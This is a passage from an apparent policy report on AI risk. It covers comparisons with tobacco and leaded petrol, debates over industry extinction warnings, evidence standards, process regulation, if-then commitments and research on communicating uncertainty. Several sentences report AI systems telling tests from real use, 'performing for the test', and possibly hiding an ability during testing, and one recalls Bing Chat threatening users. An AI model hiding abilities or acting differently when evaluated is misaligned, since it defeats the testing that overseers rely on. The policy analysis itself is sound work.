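The closest historical match for AI is probably leaded petrol in 1925. As with AI now, serious accidents had happened but nobody could yet measure the wider harm, and most of the data came from the industry. A researcher who expressed doubt in 1925 could be honest, as Emerson was.

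This comparison has its own weakness because historians of manufactured doubt study products that turned out to be dangerous. Companies that resisted a warning and were right don't get a book like *Merchants of Doubt*. Casado's example of GPT-2, which many people had thought too dangerous to release, is one of these neglected cases. Putting AI on a list with cigarettes, lead and coal assumes that the warnings about it are correct. The list can show how an industry behaves when its product is harmful, but not that AI is harmful.

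### Warnings from the people who sell AI

Amodei, Altman and Musk have all said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, and all three called for a slowdown in September 2026. The heads of the cigarette companies never gave a comparable warning about smoking, so these statements are hard to reconcile with the tobacco comparison. Some critics think the warnings are just a better strategy than the one the cigarette companies used.

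AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published the most direct version of the comparison in April 2026. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts from the 1953 meeting at the Plaza Hotel. Kayser-Bril argues that tobacco companies asked for more evidence of present harm, whereas AI companies direct attention to potential future harm. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Then Musk and others called for a pause in AI development, but none of the executives who signed the call observed the pause. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped design. A few months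 later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act.

Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked. His evidence is mostly the order of events, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have caused both the alarm and the rush to invest. He also attributes the May 2023 statement on extinction to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published it, and leading scientists from outside the companies also signed it.

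Critics can believe the danger is real and still object to the attention it gets. In an earlier AlgorithmWatch paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but that talk of superintelligence gets "outsized attention" while existing models already need governing. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, is harsher and calls the safety work at Anthropic "elaborate safety theatre". He argues that executives who warn of extinction present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, and so escape democratic control. His examples of misplaced political energy include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, whose toughest duties fell on developers of the most powerful models, and the systemic risk sections of the EU's AI Act. These examples partly undermine his case, because if companies invented the extinction story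 to avoid accountability, it is odd that the story led to rules aimed at the largest companies.

O'Shaughnessy has better evidence. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with leading AI developers, which applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". OpenAI had lobbied for a similar limit. When Altman proposed a licensing scheme to Congress, he said it was not meant for what existing models could do. The commitments therefore largely exempted the companies' existing products, whatever Altman believed about future ones.

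Other critics see the warnings as marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology described as able to end civilisation will seem capable of handling office email. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product.

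The most common charge is that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that he was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's head of policy had asked for a national law requiring tests of advanced models and allowing unsafe ones to be blocked. Testing would burden a small company more than Anthropic, and a company that lets anyone download its model can't recall it if it later fails a test. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, goes further, accusing corporations of orchestrating the panic to obtain rules that protect existing power.

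In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) calls all these stories "clearly false". He is a blogger who has long taken the danger seriously, and his best evidence concerns people with nothing to sell. In Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with other worried people in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also points out that LeCun, the least worried of the three Turing Award winners, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

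This is strong evidence that the fear is older than the companies and extends well beyond them, so marketing can't have created it. But Alexander is mostly answering a charge of insincerity, and Serazio's point doesn't depend on that charge, because a founder may have believed in the danger since 2013 and still benefit when investors hear about it. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. Their signatures show that the worry isn't confined to chief executives, though many of the signatories probably own shares too.

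Companies' records on particular laws reveal more than their general calls for regulation, which commit them to nothing. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047, a bill about the kind of disaster Altman had warned of, and argued that the federal government should regulate advanced AI. Its president, Brockman, later helped fund Leading the Future. A company that wanted safety rules to shut out its rivals should have welcomed a law aimed at dangerous models, so the charge of seeking protective rules fits OpenAI badly. It fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic has asked for binding tests and given money to the campaign for regulation, but an honestly worried company would do the same.

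The companies oppose binding rules, but they could still be using warnings about extinction to distract people from present harms. A company could warn about distant dangers in public while lobbying against any law with immediate costs, and the White House commitments show how the two can work together. But the companies may not need the distraction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that OpenAI's staff agreements restricted discussion of harms in general, which is a much more direct way to keep attention off present problems.

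### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply. Unlike a charge about motives, the claim that such talk distracts from present harms is testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

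Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated the existential risks, immediate risks and benefits of AI. In the last experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

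The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

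In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the distraction argument predicts. After the correction, this result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.051). The third and largest experiment instead found a small, non-significant rise of 0.11 points. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but a small effect on how serious present harms seem is still possible.

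The experiments also measured ratings after a single short reading, whereas the public has now heard these warnings for years. And Kayser-Bril's complaint is about politicians and journalists, who have to divide limited time between issues, as people filling in a questionnaire do not. A committee that spends its morning on extinction can't spend it on deepfakes, even if its members worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of how people come to see AI systems as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction of individuals, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. The best evidence on those questions is still documents like the White House commitments, which are too few to show a general pattern.

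### Which lessons carry over

Almost all the ways true statements were misused in the tobacco and climate debates also apply to AI, because they never depended on whether the product was dangerous. They can also be used to exaggerate risk. Williams's 70% figure assumed no regulation and no slowdown, so anyone who quotes it as a plain forecast leaves out its conditions, just as the tobacco companies left out qualifications.

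Financial interests are a reason for suspicion in AI too, but readers can infer less from them than they could with tobacco. Nearly all the tobacco money funded doubt, so readers who knew who had paid for a statement could guess its slant. AI money funds both reassurance and alarm, sometimes within one company. At OpenAI, the chief executive warns of disaster while the president funds candidates who favour light regulation. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was delaying its sale of shares until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. The delay is better evidence of real concern than a speech because it could cost OpenAI money, though a later sale may also fetch a higher price.

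Health officials and climate scientists could answer manufactured doubt in the usual way, by telling the public that nearly all experts agreed. AI researchers would mislead people if they said the same about extinction from AI, and a sceptic could disprove it with a single survey. They can truthfully say that many of their colleagues see a serious chance of disaster but disagree about how large it is.

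The lead case offers a remedy that doesn't require agreement, which is to continue public research. The specialists who reported on leaded petrol in 1926 were cautious about banning it but insisted that the investigation continue. Their caution would have done far less damage if public research had not lapsed afterwards.

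## When is uncertainty a reason to wait, and when a reason to act?

In 1925 Robert Kehoe and Touart, the New York doctor who opposed him, drew opposite conclusions about leaded petrol from the same limited data. Each man had also decided whether it would be worse to sell a poison or to ban a useful, harmless fuel. Anyone who argues that nobody knows how dangerous AI is, so it should be left alone, has made the same kind of decision, usually without saying so.

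### How much evidence is enough?

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Carl Hempel coined the term in 1965, but the best-known argument about it is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. Rudner compared the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would demand far better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone.

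The same idea can be written as a formula. Let F be the cost of acting against a danger that turns out not to exist, and M the cost of ignoring one that does. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting is the better bet when

probability of danger > F / (F + M)

If ignoring a real danger is as bad as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 50% chance of danger. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. So a sceptic who says that disaster is unlikely has given a reason to wait only if ignoring a real danger would not be much worse than a false alarm.

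Some philosophers objected that scientists should simply report the probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner answered that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that it is correct, which takes the same sort of judgement. His answer works well for a precise figure but less well for a wide range, because a researcher who says "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%" has accepted very little.

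Scientists make many of these judgements where no official can see them, a more stubborn difficulty that the philosopher Heather Douglas described in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Her example was dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats they had dosed for two years. Pathologists have examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times, first at Dow, then for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and then in 1990, when seven pathologists did so at the request of the paper industry. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven could not agree on how to classify some of the slides and settled the matter by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

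A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers and leave the public at risk, while one who calls them all malignant may make companies pay for controls nobody needs. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally keep a pathologist's preference for one error over the other from affecting the count, but visible liver damage could reveal which rats had received high doses. Larger studies reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million, and a study with 50 rats in each group could not have detected a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in 100.

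In Douglas's account, the consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence scientists demand, but they are never evidence themselves, so scientists are not free to see what they want to see. An AI researcher who has to decide whether a system's ambiguous answer counts as deception is in much the same position as the pathologists.

### The case for a high standard of proof

Governments have to decide whether to wait or act on AI while the technology keeps changing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence dilemma isn't only about the risks of waiting, because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm. Researchers have good data on the harm from AI-generated media but much less on dangers that might come with future systems. A legislature that required observed harm before acting could therefore regulate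 deepfakes but couldn't act to prevent a first AI catastrophe, however likely it was.

The most prominent academic case for a high standard of evidence, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), came out on 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They thought significant laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They also pointed out that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds that American and European rules used to decide which models to cover.

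The group did not define "highly committal", and the sentence containing that phrase, quoted alone, can make the article look like a case for doing nothing. But the same 17 researchers wanted more transparency from developers, suggested a register of powerful models, and called for an early warning system "as soon as possible".

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who was one of the 17, and Sayash Kapoor (2024) made a more radical argument. They argued that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none of them works for human extinction. The first is to count past cases, but there are none. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the odds of a catastrophic asteroid strike from physics and records of thousands of small impacts,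 but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less.

Good track records don't help much either, because a person can be excellent at predicting elections and still greatly overestimate rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a rival who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. To be 95% sure of telling the two apart by their scores, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

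They also argued on political grounds that when a government restricts what people may do, for example by stopping them from releasing open models, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. They said a guess does not meet that test, and they put the burden of proof on those who want the restriction.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a claim that a system is safe should require stronger evidence when the possible failure is worse and harder to undo. Aircraft regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie uses that figure only as an analogy, because AI has no accident record from which to calculate a failure rate. Navaie, Narayanan and Kapoor all reason from the harm a mistake could do, but Navaie fears a disaster while the other two fear needless limits on freedom.

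Narayanan and Kapoor are persuasive that nobody should base a costly decision on the difference between a 0.1% and a 10% chance of extinction. They are less persuasive when they add that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, because that is also a forecast about an unprecedented future. As a reader pointed out beneath their essay, uncertainty should apply to both sides of the argument. Refusing to use numbers doesn't avoid a judgement about the risk either, because leaving development alone is sensible only if the expected harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it. They still wanted governments to act, by choosing policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

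### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a government that waits for evidence will get a biased sample. Some of the bias arises because companies don't always disclose what went wrong. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, as a subtle prejudice in a model's output is than a crude slur. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record had reassured engineers who should have listened to warnings.

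Companies also have a legal reason not to create evidence. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a design flaw may later help an opposing lawyer win. A company may therefore prefer not to write its risks down unless the law requires it.

Their main proposal depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may build or release, while process regulation, which made up much of SB 1047, limits only how they work. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think poor understanding is a reason to adopt process regulation, because such rules are meant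 to reduce it.

They listed 15 measures of this kind, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

They answered two objections. The first was that the paperwork would burden developers, and they replied that the largest companies had already promised to do much of it. The second was that reporting would lead to stricter rules later. They wrote that it might, but only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information. This is a good answer, but it assumes that people would read the reports fairly, and a company that has to publish every failed test gives material to anyone who profits from alarm.

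The two kinds of rule are not as distinct as the argument requires. A law that requires models to pass a test before release is a process rule, but it also bans the release of any model that fails. SB 1047 would also have made developers liable, so someone could reasonably support its reporting requirements and still oppose the bill. Casper and colleagues call the cost of an unnecessary registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form but much less so for an outside audit of every new model.

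Process rules can also produce bad evidence. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) criticizes oversight for relying on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test". Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so compulsory testing could miss a dangerous ability. Records of what goes wrong in real use would be harder to distort this way. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (2026), an opinion article in Knowledge at Wharton, calls for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms.

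Academic research has a similar weakness. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Nine discussed their limitations openly, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was tiny and one person did the coding, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, researchers in the field usually admit their doubts but do less well at reducing them.

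Casper and colleagues also quiz readers with three unattributed quotations in which people ask for more evidence before acting. The sources are a cancer doctor who testified about smoking in 1965, a 1990 paper by the climate sceptic Fred Singer, and a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The quiz is hard because honest and dishonest calls for evidence use the same words, so it can't show that Lofgren's call was dishonest. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against judging people by quotations out of context.

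### Which decisions can a vague estimate settle?

An example with invented figures shows how the same uncertainty can justify one policy and not another. Suppose that an AI accident would cost $100 billion and that nobody knows how likely it is in the coming year. A reporting rule would cost $50 million for the year and cut the risk by a tenth. A one-year pause in development would cost $20 billion and halve the risk. A policy pays for itself when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost, so:

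break-even probability = cost of the policy / (share of the risk removed × size of the loss)

The reporting rule is justified if the yearly probability is above 0.5% ($50 million divided by $10 billion), and the pause if it is above 40% ($20 billion divided by $50 billion). Even if experts can say only that the probability is "1% to 10%", that is enough to settle both decisions, because the whole range is above the first threshold and below the second.

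The answer changes with the size of the loss.

| Loss from the accident | Reporting rule pays above | Pause pays above | What "1% to 10%" settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.5% | 40% | Adopt the rule, reject the pause |
| $1 trillion | 0.05% | 4% | Adopt the rule; the pause stays open |
| $10 trillion | 0.005% | 0.4% | Both pay |

With a loss of $1 trillion, the 4% threshold for a pause falls inside the experts' range, so their uncertainty matters a great deal to that decision but still not at all to the reporting rule. The loss in the bottom row is closer to that of an AI catastrophe. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths would be a loss of about $10 trillion.

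The table also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any measure, and some people treat extinction as a nearly infinite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The calculation also assumes that a pause would reduce the risk, which better estimates of the danger can't settle. If a pause let less careful developers take the lead, it could increase the risk, and then no probability of disaster would justify it.

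The case for the reporting rule depends less on such guesses. Even with a loss of only $100 billion and a probability of 1%, the rule would break even if it cut the risk by a twentieth instead of a tenth. It could also pay for itself through the information it provides. Suppose the loss is $1 trillion and the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. A government that had to choose now would use the average, 5.5%, and order the pause, for an expected net gain of $7.5 billion. A government that knew the true probability would pause only if it was 10%, and its expected net gain would be $15 billion.

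Knowing the answer is therefore worth $7.5 billion. Even a 1% chance that the reports would reveal it is worth $75 million, more than the rule costs. All of this gain comes from avoiding an unnecessary pause, so opponents of a pause also have a reason to want the reports. But this calculation holds only if the information arrives before the accident, which nobody can promise.

### Ozone and swine flu

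Governments have acted on incomplete evidence before, with mixed results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any damage. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, far more than the models had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others blamed air movements or the sun.

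On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialised countries to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were flying into the ozone hole that month, and within weeks scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone. The signatories had agreed to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and as the evidence grew they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. In a passage from *Merchants of Doubt* that Casper and colleagues quote, Oreskes and Conway observe that the early predictions led people to look for damage.

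The treaty shows that governments can sometimes adopt substantive regulation under uncertainty, not only process rules. But CFCs were easier to regulate than AI because laboratory chemistry already supported the claim that they could deplete ozone, a handful of companies made most of them, and substitutes were feasible. CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the damage would have continued long after governments had waited for proof. Irreversible harm is an argument for early action on AI too, but AI has no cheap substitute.

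The American government's response to swine flu in 1976 went much worse. In February an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Experts thought a new pandemic was possible but could not say how likely it was, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appeared to have caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

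Preparing for a danger can be right even if the danger never appears, just as insurance can be worth having on a house that never burns down. The officials' mistake was probably in how they prepared. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, report that Russell Alexander, one of the government's expert advisers, asked what evidence would make officials stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting everyone at once. He got no clear answer. A stockpile would have kept both options open at much lower risk, but the officials committed themselves early without agreeing on what would make them stop.

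### Where the two sides now agree

Since 2024 the two academic camps have moved closer together, mostly towards process regulation. In July 2025 Bommasani and most of the 2024 group acknowledged in *Science* that people had sometimes used calls for evidence to justify inaction, as with tobacco and fossil fuels. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, both to officials and to the public. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, track harms afterwards and protect independent researchers from legal threats. Most of these measures resemble ones that Casper and colleagues had listed five months earlier.

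Narayanan and Kapoor found similar common ground with people whose expectations about AI are very different from theirs. They wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves explosively within a few years. All of them supported compulsory transparency about safety measures, regular independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a rapid, secret leap in AI capabilities would be dangerous. The worked example suggests why they can agree on such policies, since an inexpensive rule that produces information is worth having under almost any estimate of the risk.

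International researchers have asked for much the same in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls on policymakers to establish more "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Narayanan advised on it. Their involvement shows agreement only about the state of the evidence, because the report makes no policy recommendations.

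They still disagree about which companies the rules should cover. The *Science* group warns against deciding by computing power or cost alone, while Casper and colleagues think these may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate AI systems well. The larger disagreement is about substantive rules. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, and Bommasani's group wants strong evidence before any highly committal step.

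If-then commitments allow progress without settling how likely a danger is. A company or government names a dangerous ability in advance and the protection it will require if that ability appears. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer would have to secure the model against theft and prevent determined users from extracting such advice. People who think the ability will never appear give up little by signing up, because if they are right, the protection will never be needed.

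Supporters of this approach disagree about enforcement. Some would leave the commitments voluntary, some would have governments write them, and others would require companies to write their own and follow them. Transformer preferred the last option. It argued that too little was known to put specific triggers into law, but that companies under competitive pressure would break voluntary promises. It also warned that a legislature that waited for a trigger before starting work might need another two years to pass anything.

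An if-then commitment settles Alexander's question in advance, but it works only if someone can tell when the condition has been met. If a model hides an ability during testing, the tests would not show that the condition has been met, and a company that writes its own conditions may choose ones it expects never to meet.

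## What happens to trust and support when researchers admit uncertainty?

A reporting rule can be worth having whether the yearly risk of an AI accident is 1% or 10%, but legislators are unlikely to pass one if they stop believing researchers who give so wide a range. Many scientists fear this loss of trust. In dozens of experiments, mostly about health, the climate and official statistics, psychologists have found that people who admit uncertainty usually lose little trust, and that how they admit it matters more than whether they do. But most of these experiments don't include an opponent who uses the admission against them, which is the situation this report is about.

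### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of admitting that a number might be wrong. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000 for unemployment). A third group saw no range but read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who had produced it.

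Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, ran a similar test on 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table gives average trust in both experiments, on a scale from 1 to 7.

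| | Estimate only | Estimate and range | Estimate and vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number, van der Bles and colleagues | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the source, van der Bles and colleagues | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Trust in the number, Kerr and colleagues | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Trust in the source, Kerr and colleagues | 4.67 | 4.61 | 4.55 |

Van der Bles and colleagues pooled four online experiments with 4,249 participants. Compared with giving a bare estimate, adding a vague warning about uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, and adding a range lowered it by 0.15. If trust follows a bell curve, about 71% of the people who saw the bare estimate trusted it more than the average reader of the vague warning did, and about 56% trusted it more than the average reader of the range did. Both figures would be 50% if there were no effect. Trust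 in the source fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the vague warning and hardly at all with the range.

In an experiment in October 2019, the BBC News website showed some visitors a story saying that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, and showed others the same story with "between 3.7% and 4.1%" added. Among the 1,531 people who answered a survey, those who saw the range thought the figure less certain but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. The respondents had chosen to take the survey and the range was narrow, so the result may not hold for other readers or wider ranges.

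The width of a range may affect readers less than it should. In one of the online experiments, some readers saw a range twice as wide as the original and others saw one half as wide, but they all thought the number was about equally uncertain. People can't tell a wide range from a narrow one if they don't know how precise unemployment figures usually are. That is a bad sign for AI risk estimates, whose most important feature is often a very wide range. The word "estimated" had even less effect, and most readers of "an estimated 116,000" thought it no more uncertain than the plain number.

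Unemployment and tigers can be counted, but the risk of an AI catastrophe has to be forecast. Kerr and colleagues tested a forecast in an experiment with 2,309 people in Britain. Half read about the current number of COVID-19 deaths a day, and half read that the number in the coming week would be about 591, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or in the people who made it, while the vague warning again lowered trust in the number. This result is useful, but forecasts of AI catastrophe are very different. Researchers could check the COVID-19 forecast within a week, and the upper end of its range was about three times the lower end. An honest range for AI catastrophe might run from 0.1% to 20%, and nobody will be able to check it for decades, if at all. Kerr and colleagues also cite a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range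 for future deaths reported less trust in scientists generally.

People can also react in opposite ways even when the average effect is close to zero. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports a set of American studies of environmental health risks in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. Someone trying to stir up distrust of AI researchers could start with that second group.

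### Unknowns that nobody can put a limit on

According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults predictions of sea-level rise over the next hundred years. One group read only the most likely figure, about 4 feet. A second group also read the worst case, 7 feet, and a third also read both the worst case and the best case, 1 foot. The share of people who reported high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher in the group that saw the full range than in the group that saw only the most likely figure. Adding just the worst case did not raise trust.

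Half of the participants then read an extra sentence saying that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". Among people who had seen the full range, this eliminated the gain, and high trust was 4.9 points lower than in the group that saw only the single figure. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, class the effect of the range with the caveat as statistically non-significant, so the safer reading is that the caveat cancelled the benefit, not that it did harm.

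Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty with "predictable bounds" and avoid overwhelming people with factors that no one can quantify. This works for sea level because physics sets rough limits, and the factor that is hard to quantify, storm surge, is a complication. It transfers badly to AI, because the ends of a range for AI catastrophe are usually the opinions of the most and least worried people in the sample, and the unquantifiable part is most of the problem. A researcher who followed the advice would gain some trust by leaving out the main thing the public needs to know.

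### Disagreement does more damage than imprecision

Gustafson and Rice's review covers 48 papers reporting 68 experiments on 38,947 people. They sorted the messages into four groups: admissions of a known gap in knowledge, such as "more research is still needed"; numerical ranges and probabilities; reports that experts or studies disagree; and general reminders that scientific knowledge may change. Reports of disagreement had a negative effect in 17 of the papers and a positive effect in none. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect. Admitting a gap had mixed effects: in a 2008 study, 601 students trusted scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own cancer studies, but a 2017 experiment with 880 people found no effect.

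The pattern is real, but the studies are less consistent than the summary suggests. Gustafson and Rice's table includes a 1995 experiment on chemical hazards in which giving a range raised trust in the source but lowered its perceived expertise. Many of the samples were small or made up of students, and a count of significant results gives little information about the size of the effects. Some of the reactions counted as negative are also sensible, since a reader who learns that experts disagree is right to conclude that the experts are less certain. In seven of the 17 papers, the only drop was in how certain readers thought the scientists were or how certain the readers themselves felt.

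In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared the four kinds of uncertainty in one experiment. They gave 2,247 Americans a simulated news article about climate change, the labelling of genetically modified food or the dangers of vibrating farm machinery. Each article contained one kind of uncertainty or none. Gaps, ranges and general reminders made no significant difference to whether people believed the claim, trusted its source or intended to act on it. Disagreement had some small negative effects, but only for climate change, the most politically divided of the three subjects in America.

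*Conflictive Uncertainty* (2025), a set of experiments comparing conflicting information with merely ambiguous information, found a larger gap. When people read about a medicine, they rated the sources' credibility at 49 on average for ambiguous information and 38 for conflicting information. When the sources were doctors, the averages were 62 and 51. Both gaps were about half a standard deviation.

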